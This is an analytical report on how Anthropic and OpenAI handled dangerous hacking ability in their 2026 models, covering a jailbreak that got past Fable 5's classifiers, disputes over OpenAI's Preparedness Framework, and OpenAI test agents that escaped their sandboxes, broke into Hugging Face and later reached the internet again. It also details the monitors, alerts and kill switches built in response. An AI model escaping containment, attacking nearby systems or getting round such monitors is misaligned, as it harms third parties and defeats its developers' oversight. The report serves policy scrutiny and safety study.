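Both statements could have been true when Anthropic made them. The company later said it had moved staff from other teams in the month before launch, doubling the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem. It had also taken the intermediate step it promised in April. Opus 4.6 had no safeguards that blocked hacking requests, but by May Anthropic was exempting approved security professionals from such safeguards on its newer public models. Anthropic never published a standard that the safeguards failed in May and met in June, so outsiders could not see what had changed its assessment.

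At launch, Anthropic said that Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 were the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to everyone with the full safeguards, while the Glasswing organizations got Mythos 5, with its hacking safeguards lifted, as an upgrade to Mythos Preview. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger in most cases, at less than half the price.

The press largely treated this as the release of the withheld model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) described Anthropic as going from "no existing safeguards were sufficient" to a public version in less than three months. A picture caption in Nolan's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026) recalled the company's earlier view that the model was too dangerous. Fable 5 was strictly a different model, but for anyone worried about the hacking ability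 itself, that matters much less than whether the safeguards worked.

Those safeguards relied on classifiers, which Anthropic had used against biological weapons since Opus 4. When a classifier detected a risky request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead of Fable 5. The classifiers covered hacking, most of biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's skills. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, and said they intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It also began keeping business customers' traffic for 30 days to help detect attacks spread over many requests.

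Anthropic reported several results in their favor:

- With the classifiers on, Fable 5 made no progress on a set of hacking tasks, although nobody tried to evade the classifiers in this test.
- An outside partner sent harmful single requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and Fable 5 complied with none of them.
- An external bounty program produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing.

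However, the UK AI Security Institute had made progress toward a universal jailbreak in a brief first round. Anthropic disclosed this and released the model anyway, arguing that nobody can prevent such jailbreaks completely and that it aimed to make them slow and difficult enough to catch. This is a lower standard than the April wording might suggest. At launch, Anthropic summarized its April promise as safeguards "strong enough to reliably prevent misuse".

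### Why Fable 5 went offline

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

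The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, whose cloud division was part of Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code to demonstrate an exploit.

Anthropic disputed the grounds for the directive from the start. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. When Anthropic later tested other models on the same material, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could reproduce the exploit, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

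If that comparison is right, the bypass gave attackers nothing they could not already get from other tools. Anthropic explains the failure by what it calls a safety margin. It sets its classifiers to also block requests that are probably harmless, so that a small failure exposes only routine work. The Amazon technique unlocked work within this margin but not the dangerous abilities. Still, the classifiers let through something Anthropic meant them to stop, and the government knew of a working bypass within three days of launch.

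Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and the government's letter gave no details of its concern. The company reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That favorable judgment comes from the government that had ordered the suspension, but Anthropic's account of it is secondhand.

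Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupted ordinary coding more often. The government lifted its controls on June 30, after 18 days, and access resumed on July 1. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* linked the decision to the added safeguards.

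The government may have been worried about wide access to this class of model, and not just about one bypass of the safeguards. On June 26 it had already allowed a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers to use Mythos 5 again. Fortune (2026) reported that the government's letter did not mention any change for Fable 5. The version without hacking safeguards therefore came back first, for users the government had approved. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) also reported that Washington had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

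### Restricted and public versions after June

Anthropic kept the two-version arrangement for its 5.1 models in September, as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported, and for its 5.2 models in November. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page describes the same method as in June, in which weaker models answer many questions about hacking and biology.

Restricted access has meanwhile become less important than the classifiers, because a public Anthropic model now scores higher on two hacking tests than one the company restricted in September, and only safeguards keep the public from using that ability. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page gives scores for the public model, Claude Opus 5.5, which the company recommends for everyday work. With its safeguards off, Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, compared with 61.7% for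 the restricted Mythos 5.1. On a second test, which involves rediscovering known vulnerabilities, Opus 5.5 scored 81.3% and Mythos 5.1 scored 78.3%.

### The charge that danger is good advertising

Skeptics saw the April announcement as marketing, because calling a model too dangerous to release also advertises its power. Gizmodo published this criticism and called an earlier leak about Anthropic's work a "de facto advertisement". But its writer came to think the leak was real, because Anthropic soon accidentally leaked some of its own source code.

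The usual precedent is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI withheld the full model for fear of misuse and published a small version instead. It released larger versions in stages, and the full model that November. Several of Anthropic's founders, including its chief executive Dario Amodei, worked at OpenAI at the time. GPT-2 now looks harmless, so anyone who remembers the episode has reason to doubt a second warning from some of the same people.

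In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi argues that OpenAI acted out of general caution because it did not know what effects GPT-2 would have, while Anthropic withheld its model over a specific ability. He considers the caution about GPT-2 reasonable for its time. A specific claim is easier to check, and several outsiders checked Anthropic's.

On the day of the announcement, the programmer Simon Willison found the March fix for the OpenBSD flaw and confirmed that the surrounding code was 27 years old (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). He agreed that such warnings are "a great way to build buzz around a new model", but thought this one was justified. He also quoted maintainers of the Linux kernel and of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, who said that security reports written with AI had recently become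 good. Their experience was with AI tools in general, so it supports the trend better than any claim about Mythos Preview. Mozilla's results and the UK institute's tests are stronger evidence for the model itself.

Together these findings show that Anthropic did not invent the danger. They do not refute the point about publicity, since a true warning can also promote a product. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic published a 244-page system card for a model it was not selling commercially. The card gave outsiders claims to test, but it also advertised the company's abilities, and the tests cannot distinguish between these two motives for publishing it.

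The tests also don't establish how long the model needed to stay restricted. Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start, but by May 22 maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws it had reported to them. Another 827 confirmed flaws were waiting for disclosure. Anthropic expected many more patches because the normal disclosure period had not ended. But it made public release conditional on its safeguards and did not promise to wait for the patches.

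### Whether Anthropic did what it promised

Anthropic kept its promise not to release Mythos Preview to the public, and approved organizations later moved to Mythos 5. The promise was less restrictive than it sounded, because it covered only one model, and a public model of similar ability followed nine weeks later.

Whether Anthropic met its condition for releasing a similar model is *disputed*. Fable 5 launched with new safeguards that blocked the kinds of request listed in the April system card, but there is disagreement over whether they were strong enough. The public evidence somewhat supports Anthropic's position, since the Amazon bypass apparently gave users nothing they couldn't get from weaker models. However, the US government thought the risk serious enough to stop access, and it has not explained its reasoning in detail. Anthropic also never defined "strong enough" in a way that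 would let others judge whether the safeguards qualified.

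## OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds: GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic held back Mythos Preview although its safety framework did not require it to. OpenAI's framework does set rules for hacking ability, with thresholds called High and Critical, and the company applied both in 2026. In February it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, as High. On September 1 it declared GPT-6 Astra Critical, and two days later it began releasing the model. When a model reaches Critical, the framework requires OpenAI to stop development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate. The company does not appear to have published such a standard.

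### What High and Critical mean for hacking

The definitions use two terms from computer security. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers don't know about, so they have had no chance to fix it. A hardened system is one whose owners have made it difficult to attack. OpenAI gives two tests for each threshold, and a model needs to meet only one.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Automate whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or automate the finding and exploiting of flaws that matter in practice | Find and exploit zero-days "of all severity levels" in many hardened critical systems with no human involved, or invent and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from only a general goal |
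| The danger | Existing kinds of attack become far more numerous, and defenders lose ground | A single actor causes a catastrophe, for example by hacking military or industrial systems |
| What OpenAI must do | Apply security controls that meet its High standard, guard against misuse for external deployment, guard against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment, and support better cyberdefense | Halt further development until it has specified a Critical standard |

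Safeguards against misuse deal with malicious users, but a model can act against its developers' intentions even when every user is honest. Safeguards against misalignment address that risk.

The framework's appendix describes safeguards for High over several pages but has no equivalent section for Critical. This was defensible in April 2025, when OpenAI had no Critical model and could not know exactly what protection one would need. The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". OpenAI also writes that it expects "to further update this Preparedness Framework before reaching such a level". Readers could conclude from these two passages that OpenAI would set the rules for a Critical model before it had one.

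### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026. Altman wrote that it was the company's first model that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI was more careful in the system card, where it said it had no definitive evidence that the model reached High but was treating it as High anyway, much as it had done with ChatGPT agent in biology. The safeguards it named at launch were safety training, automated monitoring, restricted access to advanced capabilities, and enforcement supported by intelligence on attackers. Most of these protect against malicious users.

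Within days, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the other kind of safeguard that High requires, protections against misalignment (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). California has required large developers to follow their own published frameworks since January 2026, so the group accused OpenAI of breaking the law as well as a promise. The state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

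OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the system card. According to this clarification, OpenAI must apply the extra protections only when a high risk of hacking occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work for long periods without human direction. The company said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability.

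The framework lists each capability's risks and safeguards in separate columns. In the safeguards column, OpenAI requires protection against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment, with no condition about autonomy. The phrase "in conjunction with" comes from the risk column, where it introduces a scenario in which an autonomous model gets past OpenAI's sandboxes and monitors, leaving the company unable to track any other risk.

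OpenAI therefore bases its reading on the purpose of the safeguard. If the safeguard exists to prevent that scenario, a model without long-range autonomy does not need it. The Midas Project relies on the requirement as OpenAI wrote it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, agreed with The Midas Project and said the documents did not look ambiguous to him. He thought OpenAI should have admitted that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release.

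The framework's appendix lists five arguments that OpenAI can use to show that its safeguards against misalignment are good enough. One is that the model lacks the ability to act autonomously. The appendix therefore presents a lack of autonomy as a way to meet the requirement, whereas OpenAI cited it in its reply to the Midas Project as a reason the requirement did not apply. To meet the requirement this way, OpenAI has to provide evidence, and the appendix calls for tests showing that the model cannot act autonomously in the way OpenAI fears.

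As evidence, OpenAI said that indirect tests had found no long-range autonomy and that its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. But it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability. The Midas Project added that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already led public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That makes indirect tests a weak basis for ruling out that GPT-5.3-Codex could carry out a long cyberattack alone, though it does not prove that the model could.

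The text supports the critics' claim that OpenAI owed safeguards against misalignment. It is harder to judge whether OpenAI had in effect provided them, because the duty concerns large-scale internal deployment and outsiders know little about how OpenAI's staff used the model. The timing of the clarification also counts against OpenAI, which explained the rule in a document published with the model when it could have amended the framework beforehand.

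### Claims that a model reached Critical in July

The argument resumed in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, reportedly working on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune that the models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were now. His point is fair for the July models, but the break-in does not show what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in February.

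Some experts went further and argued that OpenAI already had a Critical model. Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) quotes Johnston as saying that "a plain reading" of the threshold supported this. Calvin said the unreleased model very much appeared to meet the definition. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the breach did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

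Johnston also acknowledged that the flaws used against Hugging Face may not have been severe enough to support his reading, because the definition requires exploits "of all severity levels". A stricter test might require the model to take control of the core of an operating system. The other route to Critical is similarly unclear, because OpenAI does not define how new a strategy must be or how well defended its target must be.

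OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about the threshold but said it was reviewing the incident. In August it said it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High. If the unreleased model had met the Critical definition, OpenAI should have halted development in July, before it announced any concern about Astra. The public evidence doesn't show whether the model met that definition, but the breach gave OpenAI a strong reason to write the missing standard immediately.

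### How OpenAI classified Astra

OpenAI announced on August 7 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which was not involved in the breach. It had reached this view the night before, after several days of tests. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* stressed that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet classified the model.

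OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. It reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) that some training and testing of Astra met the requirements, but a significant number of tasks remained paused. The company gave safety and alignment work priority in moving to the new, more secure systems.

By September 1 OpenAI had concluded that Astra was Critical, and OpenAI described several kinds of evidence:

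- Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits.
- OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen material from that test in training, so it built another from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. They affect V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra gained the ability to run its own code far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it produced much less text in doing so. It also found and used two zero-days during the test.
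- In assessments led by experts, Astra built a complete attack on a hardened browser. When the browser opened a web page file, the attack escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer.
- Astra also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user account into one with full control.

The last result comes close to the evidence Johnston had thought the definition might require. Together the findings are strong evidence of unusual ability, but they don't quite match the wording of the threshold. OpenAI described attacks on one hardened browser and one hardened operating system, while the definition refers to "many" critical systems. OpenAI also did not specify how much the experts guided the model, and the definition allows no human involvement. Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, told reporters that Astra could work across many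 well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Outsiders cannot confirm this from the published examples. But a company has little reason to exaggerate a finding that obliges it to halt development, unless it expects to gain more from the publicity than it would lose from the obligation.

### What protected Astra at release

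OpenAI said on September 1 that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", a general phrase that its framework uses for both High and Critical capability. The company had prepared for both malicious users and a model that acts without authorization.

OpenAI guarded against malicious users with refusals, classifiers and searches for abuse after conversations ended. In a test that used jailbreaks to make hacking requests, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other safeguards would have to catch the rest. OpenAI also made Astra refuse a wider range of requests from accounts the company considered risky. It monitored these accounts across conversations because an attacker can split a forbidden task into parts that look harmless.

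At first, only a small group of testers could use the strongest hacking functions. OpenAI planned to give more defenders access through a program called Daybreak Blue. It warned other users that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

OpenAI relied first on alignment and second on monitoring to prevent unauthorized actions. It built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face breach, and added decoy targets to see whether a model would attack nearby systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the decoys in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. In a separate test, Astra never tried to get around an automated reviewer that had just rejected one of its actions. OpenAI also gave the public version of Astra monitors that check the model's reasoning and actions and stop a task that looks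 unauthorized.

OpenAI ran the decoy test itself, in a simulated environment where its cyber safeguards could not intervene. The result therefore describes Astra's behavior under test conditions, not the risk from the released product. It is also weaker evidence about other ways Astra might exceed its instructions, because OpenAI modeled the test on one known incident.

### No written standard for Critical

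OpenAI developed Astra further and then released it without publishing a revised Preparedness Framework. On August 18 the company wrote that it "will evolve" the framework to bring together its safeguards for training and deployment. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) described this as rewriting the whole rulebook, which is stronger than OpenAI's wording. When OpenAI declared Astra Critical two weeks later, it still linked to the April 2025 version as its current framework.

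OpenAI's separate Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 did not fill the gap, because the company still relied on the Preparedness Framework for the most serious risks. Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, which reports a later complaint from the Midas Project, notes that OpenAI also used the Preparedness Framework to classify Astra.

OpenAI's later publications suggest that the work remained unfinished. On September 28, nearly four weeks after Astra's release began, OpenAI wrote that it was "working on a framework to codify these practices", referring to its new safety documentation for training. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported that OpenAI revised its Model Spec at the end of October. That document describes how OpenAI's models should behave, but it does not set safeguards for a Critical model.

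In November OpenAI published its fullest description of how it reviews models at each stage. The safety reviews between stages and the safety cases add to the 2025 rules, but the company did not present them as a new version of the framework or a Critical standard. It wrote that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review its decisions, whereas the 2025 framework makes the group responsible for reviewing every deployment the framework covers. The looser wording might only reflect a blog post's informal style. A formal revision of the framework would show whether OpenAI had changed the rule.

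The delay has several possible explanations. OpenAI was responding to a serious breach and may have put working safeguards ahead of a document about them. It may also have wanted to learn from Astra before setting a standard, or it may have lacked people to write one. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team still exists.

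### Two readings of the halt clause

On a strict reading, OpenAI should have stopped developing Astra by September 1 at the latest and resumed only after writing a Critical standard. Instead, it announced the classification and its plans to release the model in the same post. Four days earlier, it had restarted a large RL run for future versions of Astra.

The duty to halt may have begun sooner. OpenAI had treated both ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule out that they had reached that level. If it had applied the same caution on August 7, it would have treated Astra as Critical from that day. Its framework also requires extra safeguards during development for models that OpenAI has "forecasted to reach" Critical, so the company had obligations before the evidence was complete.

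The strict reading fits the likely purpose of the clause. A company that sets a standard in advance is less free to decide later that whatever safeguards it has are sufficient. Without a standard, OpenAI could report that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a jailbreak test, but nobody could tell whether 91.5% was a pass. The best argument for setting the standard early is that the pressure to approve a model is greatest when the model is finished and competitors are close behind.

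The clause can be read more leniently, because it says "specified" and does not require OpenAI to publish the standard or put it in the framework. In August the company did set concrete requirements for work on Astra. Programs that run model-written code had to be isolated from other systems, and no single break-in was supposed to give a model internet access. OpenAI also monitored every use of Astra with tools. If the monitors reported a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff had 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm. If they could not, they were expected to pause the activity.

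OpenAI stopped the work that did not meet these requirements. On the lenient reading, this was the halt the clause calls for, and the rest could continue because it already met the new standard. OpenAI could also argue that it classified Astra as Critical only on September 1, weeks after the requirements took effect. This argument has some force, because a company that ignored its framework would not have accepted such delays.

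It also has two weaknesses. First, OpenAI never stated that the August requirements were its Critical standard, and on August 18 it said it had only started to implement them. Second, the requirements dealt mainly with security and monitoring inside the company. For misuse by customers, OpenAI described Astra's safeguards and some test results but did not state how well the safeguards had to perform.

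The clause's wording makes this second weakness more serious. For biology and AI self-improvement, OpenAI has to specify "safeguards and security controls" that would meet a Critical standard. For hacking, it has to specify "safeguards and security controls standards". The extra "standards" may be a drafting slip, but it weakens the argument that a list of safeguards is enough.

The strict reading fits the text better, especially since OpenAI said it expected to update the framework first. The lenient reading is a reasonable account of what the company was trying to do. No one can confirm either reading without OpenAI's internal documents, which might show that its leaders approved a Critical standard before they let the work continue. If such a document exists, OpenAI could settle most of the dispute by publishing it with the sensitive details removed. The question may also come up in court,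 since California sued OpenAI in November over its safety promises (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI says it takes misalignment seriously and has strengthened its safeguards.

### When a competitor has weaker safeguards

One clause lets OpenAI lower its safeguards when a competitor's are weaker. It concerns marginal risk, the risk that one more model adds when similar models already exist. If an attacker can use a competitor's poorly protected model instead, OpenAI's precautions prevent less harm. Once OpenAI has confirmed the facts, it may relax its requirements if it judges that the overall risk does not meaningfully rise, announces the change, and stays more protective than the competitor. It must also share information to support its claim to be more protective.

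If a competitor released a model as good at hacking as Astra, without classifiers or user checks, OpenAI might open Astra's restricted functions to everyone while keeping its classifiers. OpenAI would have to announce the change and argue that attackers gained little from it.

The case for the clause is that strict safeguards have drawbacks, including for defenders who need the same abilities as attackers, and these are harder to justify if the safeguards no longer prevent much harm. The public acknowledgment also lets critics examine the decision, which they could not do if OpenAI relaxed its rules quietly.

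The requirement to stay more protective than the competitor is the weakest of these conditions. If a competitor has no safeguards, almost any safeguard is more protective, so the least careful developer could set the level of protection for everyone else. The limit on overall risk should prevent this, because a second poorly protected model may add risk by reaching more people or working better than the first, but OpenAI assesses the overall risk itself.

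The facts may also be difficult to confirm, because anyone can test a public model's safeguards, but a competitor's internal use is much harder to observe. According to InfoCom, OpenAI said in December that it has to make safety choices without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. If that is right, OpenAI will rarely be able to confirm the facts as rigorously as the clause requires, except for models that the public can use.

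The Safety Advisory Group also considers competitors' deployed models whenever it judges OpenAI's safeguards, and OpenAI does not have to announce how much this affected a particular decision. OpenAI could therefore approve weaker safeguards than it otherwise would without formally using the marginal-risk clause.

OpenAI has not publicly invoked the clause for Astra, and it justified the release by citing the strength of its own safeguards. The clause probably could not excuse the missing standard anyway, because it allows OpenAI to adjust "the level of safeguards", which is different from continuing development before any level exists.

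### Whether OpenAI kept its pledges on hacking

OpenAI *kept* its pledge to protect GPT-5.3-Codex against misuse before release. It named several safeguards at launch, and the Midas Project's complaint concerned a different requirement. It is *disputed* whether OpenAI also had to provide safeguards against misalignment for that model, and whether it did. The critics' view that these were required better fits the wording, but there isn't enough public evidence to tell whether OpenAI had them in place.

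Whether OpenAI obeyed the halt clause is also disputed. It paused a substantial part of its work on Astra and set new requirements, but it let other work continue and did not publish a standard for the requirements to meet.

OpenAI said it expected to update its framework before it had a Critical model. If that counts as a pledge, it is *broken*, because OpenAI announced a Critical model while the April 2025 version was still in force. Taken literally, an expectation is weaker than a promise, as OpenAI could reply. However, the sentence appears among the rules for Critical models, where readers would naturally take it to describe what the company was going to do.

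The finding for Astra's release is *cannot be checked*. OpenAI had safeguards, but the framework requires them to be sufficient for a Critical model, and no public standard defines "sufficient". The finding on the marginal-risk clause is also *cannot be checked*, because OpenAI has not announced that the clause's conditions apply.

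## Safeguards during training and testing: OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach

Refusals, classifiers and account checks protect the public from people who misuse a model. Developers often switch off these safeguards during tests to measure the most a model can do. OpenAI did this in July 2026 to test hacking ability, and relied on a sandbox to contain the models. A group of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) escaped the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face.

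OpenAI said in September that later tests indicated the safeguards on its commercial products at the time would have prevented the breach. If so, the models were more dangerous inside the company than they would have been with those safeguards. OpenAI had written its framework mainly for deployment. For a model rated High, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, the framework required safeguards against misalignment only for large-scale internal deployment, and a test might not count as deployment.

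### The breach and its consequences

The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* gives a timeline from Reuters and a Hugging Face co-founder. The agents first tried to escape on about July 9 and were inside Hugging Face's systems from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's staff didn't find clues in their own logs until the following weekend, after Hugging Face had called in the FBI.

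The agents took about 17,600 actions over several days, as Shivam reported in *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face*. They downloaded source code and other internal information. According to Hugging Face, the only customer content they opened was solutions to the hacking test, stored in five datasets. The agents also reached the systems of a customer of the cloud company Modal. IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox* notes that Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the models and datasets it hosts for the public.

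Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, wrote that the breach was serious but had limited immediate consequences, and that similar behavior inside a hospital or power grid could have done much more harm. Observers told him the breach was the first real case of the loss of control that researchers had long worried about.

OpenAI had warnings before the breach. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that models under test had reached the open internet by May 26 and that an internal team noticed. OpenAI concedes in its technical report on the incident that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response. Sabin (2026) is blunter, writing in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

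OpenAI therefore had two problems. According to Reuters, it did not by default monitor the separate system on which it tested models, so it could miss an escape. It had also seen an escape in May and left the weakness in place long enough for a worse escape in July. Better monitoring solves the first problem but does little to ensure that OpenAI fixes a weakness after seeing an escape.

Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, told IT Brew that OpenAI had perhaps been "a little sloppy" with its tests. But other developers had evidently trusted their test environments too much, too. Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that Claude models had breached three organizations during tests. An Infosecurity Magazine headline described this as an escape. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the tests were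 misconfigured and went back to April. Meta has also reported a breach during one of its own tests.

### What OpenAI promised in August

OpenAI responded first by stopping work. Right after it learned of the breach, it paused any research run in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then examined the runs one by one before letting them resume. On August 18 it published a fuller account, with five measures that outsiders could later compare with its conduct:

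- It had paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, while it strengthened and attacked its own research systems.
- It was holding back its largest planned RL run until smaller runs had tested its safeguards and produced more evidence that the models behaved as intended.
- It extended monitoring to all RL training and testing with tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.
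- It aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system picked up worrying activity.
- It expected staff to pause an activity if they could not clear a top-priority alert, one about a likely security breach, within 30 minutes.

Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) had suggested a week earlier that OpenAI's slowdown might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

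OpenAI reported the first measure only after taking it, so nobody could hold the company to it in advance. The second measure set a condition, but OpenAI did not specify how much evidence would meet it. The company restarted the run ten days later, on August 28, and said it had put new safety and security requirements in place. It kept some smaller experimental runs on hold.

The monitoring pledges are more precise. OpenAI had previously focused its monitoring on internal deployment and frontier RL runs, which it considered riskiest, and left some other tool use unmonitored. Under the new system, small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which use more computing power to check the model's reasoning and actions for signs of unauthorized access, data theft, destruction or attempts to defeat safeguards.

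OpenAI estimated that all this adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors, though the figure varies a lot between kinds of work. The estimate covers only the monitored work, not all of OpenAI's computing. The extra computing is still a considerable burden for a company short of time and computing power, which is a reason to doubt that the August announcement was only for show. It also gives staff a standing incentive to argue that a particular run doesn't need monitoring.

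### The escape on September 20

A month later, a model escaped again while training on a search task that OpenAI meant to run entirely offline. It reached the live internet and sent a public chatbot a trial question and then 18 requests for help, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. The damage was trivial compared with July's, but OpenAI had spent the weeks since then trying to prevent another escape. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported that the upgrades made after July were insufficient.

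OpenAI's account of the incident allows a fairly direct comparison with its August promises.

| What OpenAI set out in August | What happened on September 20 |
|---|---|
| Isolate risky work from the internet, so that no single break-in gives a model access | The model reached an outside service |
| Issue an alert within 30 minutes of picking up worrying activity | The alert came about 15 minutes after the model made contact |
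| Pause the activity if staff cannot clear a top-priority alert within 30 minutes | A person began reviewing the alert 3 minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours |

Containment failed, but detection met its target. OpenAI measured the 15 minutes from the model's first contact with the outside service, a stricter starting point than the one in its August pledge.

The response was much slower. An automatic stop should have ended the run but failed, as TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported, so staff had to end it by hand. A staff member was looking at the problem within about 18 minutes of the escape, so most of the delay came after a person knew about it. OpenAI said it was revising its procedures for intervening.

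One possible reason is that OpenAI had been misreading some alerts. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that when an agent didn't get the information it was seeking, OpenAI sometimes concluded that the agent had failed to get out, even though it had contacted outside services. It is unclear whether this happened on September 20.

Mediafax also reports that OpenAI searched its records and found other agents that had also reached outside services. The monitoring system had not given all of these cases the severity rating OpenAI expected. The 15-minute figure therefore comes from a case the system handled well, and OpenAI's average performance may be worse.

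OpenAI had also trained against this kind of behavior. According to *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions*, the training process correctly penalized what the model did, but OpenAI still decided not to resume training that model. A penalty makes a behavior less likely but cannot undo an attempt that has already reached the outside world. The model is still learning during RL, so the developer needs containment that works even when the model misbehaves.

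### The second pause

OpenAI first stopped the affected run, then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. This was a much broader halt than the summer's pause in RL training for deployment. While the pause was still in force, OpenAI said publicly that work would resume once it had confirmed that it had closed the gap and had done additional red-teaming (attacking its own systems to find weaknesses).

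To close the gap, OpenAI added two independent layers of blocking, either of which should be enough to prevent a repeat. It restricted outside requests to an approved list and began building better detection of abnormal traffic. It also sped up its search for other indirect routes out, because the September model used a different method from the July agents and a future model may use another.

The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that training resumed on October 1 with the models cut off from the internet. IT之家, a Chinese technology site, cites OpenAI's November account in reporting that the pause lasted 11 days. That would put its start on September 20, so the count seems to begin with the incident itself. OpenAI decided on the wider pause only after the incident, so the wider pause may have lasted less than 11 days.

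The first condition was reasonably specific, since engineers can test whether a known gap is closed. The second was loose, because OpenAI did not say how much red-teaming it would do or what result would keep the pause in place. Even so, announcing conditions during a pause gives critics something to ask about when the company resumes. The August announcement, which described a pause after the fact, gave them less to ask about.

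In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a system for stopping research runs faster. Each research job gets an identifying number, and whenever the job requests output from a model, the system checks whether the job still has permission. Once someone revokes permission, the model stops producing output for that job within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, it blocks every request until it works again.

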